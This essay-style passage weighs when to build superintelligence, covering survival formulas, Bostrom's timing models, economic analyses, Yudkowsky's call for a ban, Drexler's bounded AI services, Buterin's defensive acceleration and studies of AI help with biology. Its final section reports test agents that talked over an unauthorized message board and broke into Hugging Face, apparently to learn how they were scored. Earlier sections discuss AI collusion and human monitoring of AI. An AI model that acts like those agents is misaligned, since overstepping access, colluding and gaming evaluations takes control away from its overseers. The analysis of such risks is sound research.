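Bostrom's book also distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, so it grows with the time spent there. People face step risk once, when they make a transition. A family living below a cracked dam faces a state risk, and it would face a step risk in driving to safety over an icy mountain pass. If the family waits for the ice to melt, the drive will be safer, but they will spend longer below the dam.

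McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, estimated the risk of building superintelligence and the risk of waiting. He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research would lower this by about one percentage point. For state risks such as nuclear war, climate change and asteroids, he used Ord's estimates, which total about 0.003 percent per year. On these figures, waiting a year would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added, and waiting a thousand years would add only about 3 percent in state risk.

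His comparison is much closer when he includes engineered pandemics and other future technologies, which he treats as step risks. From Ord's figures he gets about 8 percent for the century, similar to Ord's 10 percent for AI, and he calls the choice uncertain. On his own numbers, waiting still looks better. Eight percent over a century is a little under 0.1 percent per year, and he expects safety research to remove a full percentage point of risk per year. Hurrying would make sense only if safety research were at least ten times slower than he guesses, or if the other risks were much higher and came much sooner.

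Kenzi Amodei, whose objections appear in *Superintelligence 27*, thought the other risks might be higher. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have seen no sign of a civilization spreading among them, so some step between a lifeless planet and a spacefaring civilization must be extremely hard. If that step is still ahead of us, it probably isn't the kind of runaway AI that Bostrom feared, because such an AI would spread through space and be visible. The lack of visible civilizations would then suggest some danger that usually strikes before superintelligence. But the hard step may well be behind us, since nobody knows how rarely life begins. A commenter also pointed out that an AI could destroy its makers without colonizing the universe.

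Nanotechnology doesn't fit neatly into either category, because its invention would be a single event but the arms race Gubrud feared would endanger the world for as long as it lasted. Before the invention, the yearly risk is roughly the chance that assemblers appear that year multiplied by the chance that they then lead to disaster. If those chances were 2 percent and 20 percent, the risk would be 0.4 percent per year. The yearly risk could be much higher after the invention.

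### When waiting helps

Both kinds of risk fit into one short formula. Let *h* be the yearly risk of extinction from everything except superintelligence, and let *a*(*t*) be the risk that a superintelligence built after *t* years destroys humanity. If *h* is constant, humanity's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is:

S(*t*) = exp(−*ht*) × (1 − *a*(*t*))

The first factor shrinks with every year of waiting, and the second grows if safety research makes progress. Waiting improves the odds whenever *a* falls by more than *h*(1 − *a*) per year. For example, if *h* is 1 percent and *a* is 20 percent, safety research has to lower *a* by more than 0.8 percentage points per year to justify waiting.

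Suppose a 20-year wait would bring *a* down to 10 percent. Whether to build now depends on how dangerous a superintelligence would be today.

| Yearly risk from other causes (*h*) | Chance of surviving the 20 years | Chance of surviving the wait and the launch | Building now is better if today's *a* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 99.9% | 89.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.1% | 98.0% | 88.2% | 11.8% |
| 1% | 81.9% | 73.7% | 26.3% |
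| 6% | 30.1% | 27.1% | 72.9% |

The first row uses McAleese's state risks, and the second is close to his figure for future technologies. The last row is a 70 percent chance of destruction within twenty years, about as pessimistic as Yudkowsky was in 1999. A person who believed that estimate would be right to build a superintelligence even if it had a 70 percent chance of killing everyone. Someone who accepts either of the first two rows should build one now only if it would be nearly as safe as one built in twenty years.

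*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) analyzes the same trade-off to find the best time to launch. If the risk from superintelligence, *a*, falls by a tenth of its current value each year and the other risks total 0.1 percent per year, the best time to launch under the formula is when *a* reaches about 1 percent. Starting from 50 percent, that would take nearly 38 years. Still, Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

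A government may be willing to gamble more than humanity should, because it cares most about its own survival. If it puts its own yearly risk of destruction at 1 percent, the formula implies that it should launch once *a* falls to about 9 percent. Binder concluded that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger by making the gamble attractive to such a government while it was still a bad one for everyone else. This would happen only if, without the technique, the government would have waited until the risk was even lower or until others stopped it. If it was going to launch at 9 percent anyway, a technique that let it launch at 6 percent would reduce the danger.

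The formula assumes that a successful superintelligence ends all the other risks. If it ended only half of them, *h* in the table would count only that half, and at 1 percent per year the limit for building now would fall from 26 percent to about 19 percent. If governments ignored its good advice, it would remove even less of the risk.

It also treats superintelligence as something people must build eventually. This follows if *h* is constant, because any constant yearly risk will eventually destroy humanity, which makes almost any gamble on superintelligence better than never launching one. But *h* might fall as institutions improve. If it began at 0.1 percent and halved every fifty years, the total risk over all future time would be only about 7 percent. Humanity should then build a superintelligence only if it could get *a* below 7 percent. Yudkowsky and the gradualists disagreed mainly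 about whether the danger from other technologies can be made to shrink like this.

In reality, *h* also depends on AI. If AI progress brings bioweapons and nanotechnology closer, as Forethought's researchers expect, *h* may rise just as superintelligence comes within reach. A long pause at that point would then be risky, but this is also a reason to slow down earlier, before AI has created the dangers that a guardian would have to remove. The formula also has one decision-maker choosing one date, while in practice several companies and governments choose separately, and the least cautious may set the date for everyone.

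### Counting the deaths of people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) returns to the question of speed, this time setting aside future generations and asking which launch date would be best for people alive now. Nearly all of them will die within several decades without a medical revolution, which he expects superintelligence to bring. He therefore compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

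He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could hold death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. That is true for any *x* below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

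Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows people to wait while safety improves, his formula is very close to the survival formula, with the ordinary death rate of 2.5 percent per year replacing *h*. In this model, a year's wait is as bad as a 2.5 percent risk of extinction because of the ordinary deaths during that year. If *a* starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, his formula gives a wait of about nine years and a launch with a 19 percent risk of killing everyone. The survival formula, with *h* at 0.1 percent, gave a wait of 38 years and a risk of 1 percent. Both calculations use the same forecast of AI safety, but Bostrom's includes the deaths of individuals, while the survival formula includes only the end of the species.

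The best launch date also varies from person to person. With the same starting risk and rate of progress, someone who expects to live ten more years should want a launch in about four months, while someone who expects to live sixty more should prefer to wait nearly thirteen years. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people generally have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off would shorten the best delay.

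When he adds complications to his models, the best date usually moves later if people care less about benefits in the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and earlier if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer. He also expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, with rapid gains for weeks or months and fairly fast ones for about another year. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the models alone don't support any particular policy.

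In *Full Speed Ahead*, the Swedish mathematical statistician Olle Häggström calls accelerating AI "abhorrent" under present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65, so he is one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom's paper is about. His disagreement with Bostrom must come at least partly from expecting a higher risk, or from doubting that a company racing its rivals would stop for the pause at the end. Bostrom observes that the leading developers are only a few months apart, which leaves little room for one of them to pause alone.

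*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also doesn't settle the extropians' argument, which was about the survival of the species. In a note above an online version, Bostrom explained that he had planned an analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk but set it aside for future work, "which might never get done". He does mention that he found in an earlier paper that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered that risk.

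### What economists add

Economists have asked more broadly whether faster growth makes extinction more or less likely. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) starts from the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which technology has made it possible for people to destroy themselves and they will either reach safety or perish. The paper treats state risk and transition risk separately, and speed affects them differently.

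If the danger is a state risk, moving through the perilous period faster reduces it. At 0.2 percent per year, the risk is 18 percent over a century, but about 10 percent if the same stages take fifty years. Speed doesn't reduce a transition risk this way, because people face it once however soon they reach the transition, and reaching it sooner may leave them less prepared. In an earlier model of Aschenbrenner's, which Bostrom summarizes, rich societies also spend more on safety, because they already have most of what money can buy and a longer life becomes worth more to them than extra consumption. Growth could then improve long-run survival even if it raised the danger for a while.

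This is an argument for becoming rich enough to afford protection, and it would support building superintelligence first only if AI made people richer without making them much less safe. Charles Jones of Stanford examined that trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, AI raises economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and a planner decides how long to run it. Bostrom reports that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If AI also lowers ordinary death rates, people should accept a much greater total risk.

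The extinction risk people should accept for higher income depends on how quickly extra income loses value. Suppose, as a made-up example, that people value a year of life at today's income at 5 units, and every tenfold increase in income adds 2 units. A hundredfold increase would raise the value to 9, and people should accept up to a 44 percent risk of extinction to get it. If the value instead leveled off and could never exceed 6, they should never accept more than 17 percent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports a similar divide in a model where extinction risk builds up as the economy grows. When extra income loses value quickly, the model's planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

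The economists' models omit most of what mattered to the extropians. In the two that focus on AI, it is mainly a source of wealth and danger, and it doesn't prevent a nanowar. But the models show that promises of abundance are a weak reason to hurry AI development, unless people value great wealth much more than many economists assume. Longer lives and protection from other risks are better reasons.

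### Yudkowsky's reversal

Yudkowsky has abandoned his plan to save the world by racing to build AI. He now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's position changed in steps. By 2001 he had come to see making AI friendly as a design problem that careful programmers could solve. In a 2023 *Time* article, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the largest AI training runs. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, the president of the institute Yudkowsky had founded in 2000, argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone.

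They argue that companies train modern AI systems on enormous amounts of data, and that nobody can specify or reliably read the goals that result. A superintelligence would probably end up with goals that have no place for people. Even without hating anyone, it could kill people by using the Earth's matter and energy for its own purposes, and people would be unable to stop it.

As Bostrom describes it, Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal is for nations to jointly enforce a ban on advanced AI, its computing infrastructure, and research into better algorithms. *The Problem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that nobody should build superintelligence at least until scientists agree that it can be done without destroying humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares's ban has no time limit, but they apparently still want superintelligence eventually. They suggest using genetic engineering to produce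 exceptionally intelligent people who could work out how to build it safely, although Yudkowsky once rejected enhancing humans first as too slow.

Both of his positions are consistent with the survival formula. Suppose a superintelligence built today has a 95 percent chance of killing everyone, and fifty years of work would cut this to 50 percent. Building now gives humanity a 5 percent chance of survival. If the other risks are 0.1 percent per year, waiting gives it about 48 percent. If they are 6 percent per year, roughly what he believed in 1999, waiting gives it about 2.5 percent, so building now would be better even though the AI is so dangerous. Waiting is better as long as the other risks stay below about 4.6 percent per year. Nanotechnology did not arrive when he predicted, so he has much less reason to think the other risks are that high. He also now believes that people can use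 the time to make superintelligence safer.

But he needs the ban to work, and his own earlier argument that nobody could suppress AI indefinitely is a reason to doubt that it would. Large AI projects now depend on data centers that are hard to hide, which gives governments a way to enforce a ban, but Bostrom warns that hardware and algorithms could keep improving during a pause until a superintelligence could run on ordinary consumer machines. He also worries that the work might move to less cooperative countries, and that the measures needed to enforce a ban might push the world toward totalitarianism.

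Others dispute the 95 percent figure. One reader of *The Problem* objected that its argument depends on AI going from modest to overwhelming power very quickly. If progress were slower, the reader argued, researchers could find bad goals in weaker systems and fix their methods before a mistake became fatal. In 1999, Yudkowsky had also counted on such a jump, as a protection against misuse. Now the prospect of a jump strengthens his case for a ban, because researchers would get only one attempt.

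### The debate of January 2026

On January 9, 2026, Yudkowsky debated AI online with Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg, all prominent on the old extropian list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes the debate from the viewpoint of a writer who says he is firmly pro-AI.

More stressed the danger of not building advanced AI, arguing that everyone alive is dying of aging and that AI could help prevent it. This is Bostrom's surgery argument, and it doesn't involve nanotechnology. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths per day, or about 62 million per year. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, so a 0.75 percent risk of extinction has about the same expected death toll as a year of those deaths. If delaying superintelligence by a year lowered its extinction risk by more than 0.75 percentage points, the delay would be expected to save more living people than it lost,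 even if superintelligence could have prevented all 62 million deaths immediately.

McAleese's guess of one percentage point per year is only slightly above that line, so More's case is far from absurd. The case is stronger if safety research is slow or if a pause would stop that research along with AI development. It is weaker if human extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths, because extinction would also prevent every future life.

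Other participants argued for combining several imperfect safeguards, which they called the "Swiss cheese" model because each slice covers the holes in the one before. They compared this to an immune system for technology, with vaccines against engineered germs and "lawyer bots" against harmful AI. Four layers that each stop 80 percent of failures would together let through fewer than 1 in 600, if the layers fail independently. They may do so, or nearly so, against a pandemic or an ordinary cyberattack. But a superintelligence trying to get through would look for a way to defeat all the layers at once, so Yudkowsky has a reason to ask for more than layered safeguards.

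His own proposal was a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centers in countries that refused to comply. This reversed his earlier advice to supporters to evade AI regulation. He said he would call the treaty a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. A treaty enforced by two great powers also raises some of the doubts More once had about a worldwide dictatorship. A war between countries with nuclear weapons might become nuclear, which would raise *h* during the delay the treaty was meant to provide.

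The participants also discussed "Moore's Law of Mad Science", a joking rule that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. If the minimum started at 160, about 1 person in 30,000 would meet it. After twenty years it would be about 147, and about 1 in 1,100 people would meet it. The rule is a warning and isn't based on data. It supports caution about publishing dangerous methods, but it also implies that waiting for a safe superintelligence gets more dangerous every year.

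The debaters disagreed about whether better AI designs are coming. Yudkowsky argued that today's language models are "black boxes", because nobody can inspect them and see why they act as they do, and he now considers his friendly AI project a failure. Others expected language models to help build more transparent AI. The Mindplex writer doubted this but wasn't worried, since human minds are black boxes too. But people live among others of roughly equal power who can resist them. And if a transparent design is coming, that is a reason to wait for it.

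### Three quadrillion dollars

The satirical Effective Altruism Forum post that mocked the missed dates for nanotechnology also attacks the practice of multiplying tiny probabilities by huge numbers of lives. It values friendly AI at $3 quadrillion by pricing a trillion expected lives (10⁵² × 10⁻⁴⁰) at $3,000 each, a figure it takes from the charity evaluator GiveWell. The writer then claims at least a 1 in 10⁴⁸ chance of personally building friendly AI for $1 million per year, and asks for the money. By the same arithmetic, paying the writer at most $20 million over twenty years would be a bargain, because the expected benefit is 10,000 lives, worth $30 million.

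The joke works because the number of future lives is so large that it determines the answer regardless of the evidence. Nobody can distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ from one of 10⁻⁴⁵, yet choosing one over the other changes the project's expected value by a factor of 100,000. No one can rule out an equally tiny chance that the project would destroy those lives either, and that would cancel the expected benefit. The post therefore refutes any argument for rushing AI that relies only on a nonzero chance of success and a vast future.

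The argument from order of arrival doesn't depend on the size of the future, so no estimate of that size refutes it. The survival formula multiplies the results of launching now and of waiting by the same value for a surviving humanity, so that value drops out of the comparison. A 20-year wait is worth it under the same conditions whether the future holds 10 billion lives or 10⁵². The size of the future matters only when survival is weighed against something else, such as the lives of people who would die during the delay.

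*Why I Reject the Longtermist Argument Against Accelerating*, another post on the same forum, uses a similar doubt to argue against slowing AI down. It argues that since experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do over twenty or thirty years, nobody can credibly predict a policy's effects over billions of years. That is a good reason to distrust detailed claims about the far future, but we do know how extinction would affect every later century. We are uncertain whether a given delay makes extinction more or less likely.

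Answering that still requires estimates of *h* and *a* for the next few decades, and such estimates have a poor record, as Yudkowsky's dates for nanotechnology show. His estimate for superintelligence is now near the top of the range. McAleese's was 50 percent for a system built in 2022, while Ord's was 10 percent for the whole century, which allowed for a good deal of safety work. At *h* = 1 percent, the limit for building now was 26 percent, so the choice between racing and waiting depends on which of these estimates is closest to right.

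## Using limited AI under human control

A middle option between racing to build superintelligence and waiting is to use very capable AI as a tool while people keep making the decisions. The AI would mainly design defenses, the work where intelligence is scarcest. People who debate whether to race or wait leave out this option when they treat superintelligence as a single thing launched on a certain date. The approach fails if people can't keep the AI within its limits, or if the same tools help attackers more than defenders.

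### Drexler's AI services

Drexler's 1986 plan for active shields relied on automated engineers to design them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) extended the idea to every kind of work, under the name comprehensive AI services. A service is a bounded job, such as translating a document or checking a bridge design for faults, that a system does with limited time and resources. The services would eventually cover everything people want done, including developing new services. The collection could then match a superintelligence at any task, although no single system would have long-term aims of its own.

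Yudkowsky had expected a seed AI to become superhuman by rewriting itself. Drexler thought self-rewriting was unnecessary, because AI research is already a collection of separate jobs, such as designing chips and improving training methods. As researchers automate these jobs one by one, progress speeds up without any program changing itself. He also separated learning from doing, since a company can train a model and then sell a frozen copy that works without learning.

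Many people who fear superintelligence argue that almost any open-ended goal would lead an AI to protect itself and gather resources, because both would help it reach the goal. Drexler accepted this for such goals. But a system with a limited task, such as designing a bridge by Friday within a budget, gains nothing by running past its deadline. Broad knowledge doesn't change this, because a system can know a great deal about the world and still have a narrow task, as a good translator does.

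The January 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* describes how people could use limited AI systems for large projects. Several systems would propose competing plans and criticize one another's. People would choose a plan with advice from other systems. Specialized systems would then carry out the parts on fixed budgets, and others would monitor the work. Human organizations already run large projects in much the same way.

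The systems might secretly cooperate against the people in charge, but Drexler argued that designers can make this very hard. Collusion is fragile if it needs many participants, if a single honest one can expose it, and if the participants have different training and opposing tasks. It is also harder if they can't communicate freely and don't know much about their situation. He thought ordinary engineering would favor most of these conditions, because people who want a reliable answer ask several independent sources.

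Drexler acknowledged weaknesses in his theory. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that services able to do everything could also build a dangerous agent. He expected someone to build one unless others prevented it, and hoped that by then the world would have strong AI-based security. He also warned that linked services might begin to act like an agent without anyone intending it, and that people might build systems simply to make as much money as possible. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the theory with him several times, called the ideas important but doubted many of the conclusions.

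People can use an obedient AI system to do harm. In a talk, Nielsen (2025) argued that the basic danger of superintelligence is that it gives people power and lowers the barriers to dangerous technologies, whether or not it escapes control. Drexler agrees that good behavior by AI would not be enough, because the people using it might be careless or malicious, and he wrote that "stable AI safety requires stable defense."

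Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* explains why rival governments might choose defense. Suppose a country holds half the world's resources today. If AI multiplies the total by a thousand and the country keeps its half, it becomes 1,000 times richer. If it seizes 90 percent, it becomes 1,800 times richer. Drexler assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth about as much as the one before. Keeping half then provides 92 percent of the benefit of seizing 90 percent, so a bid for dominance makes sense only if the chance of ending up with no gain is below about 8 percent.

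But governments also care about security, and a rival 1,000 times richer could be 1,000 times better armed. Drexler therefore wants inspections that reveal only what both sides have agreed to reveal, followed by a rapid, coordinated switch to weapons that can only defend. AI might design the inspections and the weapons, but rivals would still have to trust each other enough to begin.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

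Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is more suspicious of central authority. His *d/acc* (2025) proposes "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Like Bostrom's differential technological development, this means speeding up the technologies that protect people. Buterin adds that these technologies should not require anyone to hand more power to a central body, which may itself be dangerous. His example is government-funded virus research, which may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic.

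He illustrates success with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Sewage monitoring and public data have already stopped two outbreaks. When a new virus appears, people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it, and any modern hospital can soon make a vaccine from published instructions. Most people do little except breathe filtered air. About 60 percent wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay home if they are infected, and the disease dies out in two months.

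An outbreak shrinks when each case causes fewer than one new case on average. If the 60 percent who follow the advice never infect anyone, filtering alone must cut new infections to below 2.5 per case for the outbreak to shrink. If the advice is only half effective, filtering must cut them to below about 1.4. Filtering also works against unidentified germs, so it doesn't depend on fast science.

Buterin found the objection from people worried about AI safety most compelling. They argued that defenses like these might take decades to build, but superintelligence might be only about six years away, so people would also have to slow the dangerous technology down. His preferred answer was legal liability for those who use, supply or develop AI, and perhaps for owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without regulators having to predict what will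 go wrong. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, and Buterin admitted that liability does little to restrain armies.

If Buterin became convinced that something stronger was necessary, he would want the ability to shut down 90 to 99 percent of the world's AI computing for a year or two. Industrial AI chips might stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. The approval would cover every such chip or none, so no government could exempt its friends. This is a clever way to make a pause fair, but it would not stop chips made without the approval requirement. It would also become less useful if small AI systems working together could do what large ones do, an idea of Drexler's that *How and why to read Drexler on AI* praises. The three bodies would also hold a great deal of central power, which Buterin set out to avoid.

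### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the control problem is smaller than either Drexler or Buterin supposes. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies, which took decades to change society. They expect AI to keep improving but doubt that it will greatly outperform people assisted by AI, except in a few areas, such as chess, where speed matters.

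"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a very capable system is dangerous only if somebody gives it power or it acquires some, so most safeguards should limit its power. Engineers can restrict a system's access to what its job requires, install automatic cutoffs, make actions reversible, and audit the results. The paper opposes having a person approve every action, because people who must approve thousands of them soon stop checking them.

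"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the main defenses against misuse should be outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the harm comes from how someone combines many innocent steps. Email filters and secure browsers therefore work better than rules about what a model may write. For biological weapons, the equivalent defenses are purchasing controls and screening of DNA orders, which work against attackers whether or not they used AI.

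In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan compared these defenses with limits on who may have powerful AI. AI has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones. They also pointed out that automatic tools had been finding software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Attackers did a lot of damage with these tools, but defenders had them too and knew their own systems better. The tools eventually made software safer.

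The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the main objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Its members expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable than people. They argue that the most aggressive users will set the pace of adoption, and that the most important of these are AI laboratories, governments and armies. They accept that controls like Narayanan and Kapoor's are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but think that using them against a much more capable system would be like relying on a good password to keep out a national intelligence service.

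Another gap is that Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their analysis, because it has its own dynamics and involves secret capabilities. Their answer is therefore strongest for accidents and misuse by small groups, and it does not cover nanowar, which frightened the extropians most.

Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the U.S. government has not invested enough in the defenses they recommend. Such defenses need laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas restricting a few companies may take only an executive order. The same lack of political will has held up mandatory DNA screening, and better AI won't necessarily fix it.

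### Does AI help people make biological weapons?

All three proposals have faced the most testing in biology, because companies and researchers have tried to measure how much AI helps a beginner. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence from a real laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that imitated making a virus, using a harmless substitute. The researchers gave 77 of them the best available AI models, with the filters that block dangerous answers switched off. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet.

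Four of the 77 people with AI completed the central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The AI users got further in 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, although they could not rule out that it made no difference.

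This was partly because the models often recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

AI makes a much bigger difference to biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised beginners' accuracy on biology questions and problems from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. (The study's figure of 4.16 is a ratio of odds, so it slightly overstates the change in accuracy.) A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), compared the two studies and suggested that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. It added that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete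 beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers.

That last point matters because, as the 2001 anthrax letters suggest, the worst attackers may not be beginners. The laboratory trial also measured how well recruited participants did, so it couldn't show how many more people would try to make a weapon if AI made the task look easier. If AI made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and doubled the number of attempts, the expected number of successes would be 2.8 times as high.

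AI companies have added safeguards before the evidence of danger was conclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with tighter security and filters to block help with biological weapons, because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make one. Anthropic had run a trial in which people planned such a weapon on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares trials of this kind, lists scores 2.53 times as high with Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under its ordinary protections. Two months later OpenAI put similar safeguards on its ChatGPT agent, although it said it had no definite evidence that the system could help a beginner cause severe harm.

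More recent tests have not settled the question. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small planning exercise in November 2026 that compared its Beam model with the Chinese model Kimi K3. The result was not statistically significant and included a large outlier. Reflection concluded that neither model gives beginners material help, but the trial was too small to establish this. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. For now, the best laboratory evidence concerns AI that is more than a year old, a long time in this field.

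Reflection's exercise also shows a problem with judging each model by the risk it adds to what is already available. If ten successive models each gave attackers 10 percent more help than the one before, small trials would probably miss each increase, but the last model would give about 2.6 times as much help as the starting point.

Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey thought the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic would rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent if AI could match a team of top virologists on a difficult troubleshooting test. The institute found that a model released in April 2025 had already done so, which most of the experts had not expected until after 2030. A yearly risk of 1.5 percent means about a 14 percent chance of at least one such epidemic over ten years.

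The experts also thought that mandatory DNA screening and stronger safeguards on AI models could bring the yearly risk back down to 0.4 percent, or about 4 percent over ten years. This is the most direct support for the middle answer, because these measures could remove most of the added risk without a guardian. However, this is only a forecast, and the experts were wrong about how fast AI would improve. The beginners' poor laboratory results suggest that the experts may also have overestimated how much a high test score matters.

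Filters inside AI models are an uneven safeguard. *BioTIER* (2026) tests which models refuse dangerous biological questions, to compare safety approaches across the range of models. The range matters because an attacker needs only one capable model that answers. Filters can still slow down people who don't know where else to look.

### AI on the side of defense

AI helps design defenses, but its effect on protection is harder to see. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine built on a protein particle that scientists at the University of Washington had designed by computer. Newer AI programs design proteins much faster. But design was not the slow step even for Moderna's vaccine, and better designs shorten testing only if they fail less often.

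Disease surveillance is another promising use, since software can read far more reports than any health agency. But an earlier warning saves lives only if someone has the authority and the will to act on it. Automated systems, including one run by the Canadian company BlueDot, had flagged the pneumonia cases in Wuhan by December 31, 2019, yet most Western governments didn't take strong action until March 2020.

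AI can also help companies check DNA orders. AI design tools exposed gaps in that screening, and researchers and suppliers then worked together to narrow them. In a follow-up essay, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest also asking trusted experts to attack the whole system with AI, so that defenders find the weak points first. This would fit Drexler's scheme too, because an AI that only looks for gaps in screening has a narrow job and needs no power over anyone.

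### What cryptography shows

A clear recent test of defensive AI comes from cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on December 5, 2026, the two companies announced that unreleased AI models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies made their discoveries separately. They told the U.S. government first, withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms, and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

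The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) that the National Security Agency had already urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to newer standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery. The two companies moved their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

A replacement was available because NIST, the U.S. standards agency, had begun looking in 2016 for cryptography that could resist quantum computers. After slow committee work, it published the first finished standards in 2024. The companies said the new weaknesses did not affect these standards, though nobody on the committee had expected AI to find such an attack.

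AI had also helped to test that replacement. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on the type of mathematics behind the new standards. One described an attack, and three supported the security of some systems of this type. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the U.S. standards, but expected the attack to improve. NIST said it remained confident in the standards. This is close to what Drexler wanted, which was for AI to attack and defend a system before people decide whether to rely on it.

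Keeping the methods secret will probably help for only a limited time. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third company or a foreign government may do the same. Neither company can protect messages that someone has already recorded and can decrypt later.

The comparison with pathogens fails mainly because software can be repaired so quickly. A company can send new software to a billion devices almost overnight, and each extra copy costs almost nothing. Even so, the U.S. government had planned to take until 2035 to replace its old cryptography, because many machines are hard to update. People are much harder to protect. In the first year of COVID-19 vaccination, the fastest campaign in history, health workers gave about 9 billion doses, but around four in ten people had not received one by the end of 2021.

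Defending against a threat while keeping its details secret is also harder in biology. A bank can switch to a new standard without knowing what was wrong with the old one, but scientists designing a vaccine need to know a good deal about the germ. Defenders can test new software on copies and withdraw it if it fails, whereas a bad vaccine may hurt people before it is withdrawn. The closest biological equivalent to changing standards is probably the clean air that Buterin recommends. The equipment would take years to install everywhere, so governments would have to begin before they knew about a threat, as NIST did.

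### Could present systems be trusted as guardians?

Using AI to look for flaws in mathematics is very different from letting it police the world. An AI doing that policing would need wide access to other people's computers and laboratories, and in 2026 several AI systems took access that nobody had given them.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

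The incident challenges Drexler's scheme. He wanted limited communication, and these agents found a way around the limits. He also wanted a system in which one honest member could stop a plot, but the roughly 500 agents that stayed out did not stop the other 700. His agents would have opposing jobs, with some rewarded for catching the others. METR's findings don't show that such an arrangement would fail, but they do show that designers can't assume agents will stay separated just because they were meant to.

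The break-in is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that any system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, because the agents did the damage during a test. However, better versions of the ordinary safeguards they recommend, such as strict limits on access, might have prevented it. The damage was also survivable, and outsiders could investigate within weeks, so developers had a chance to correct their methods.

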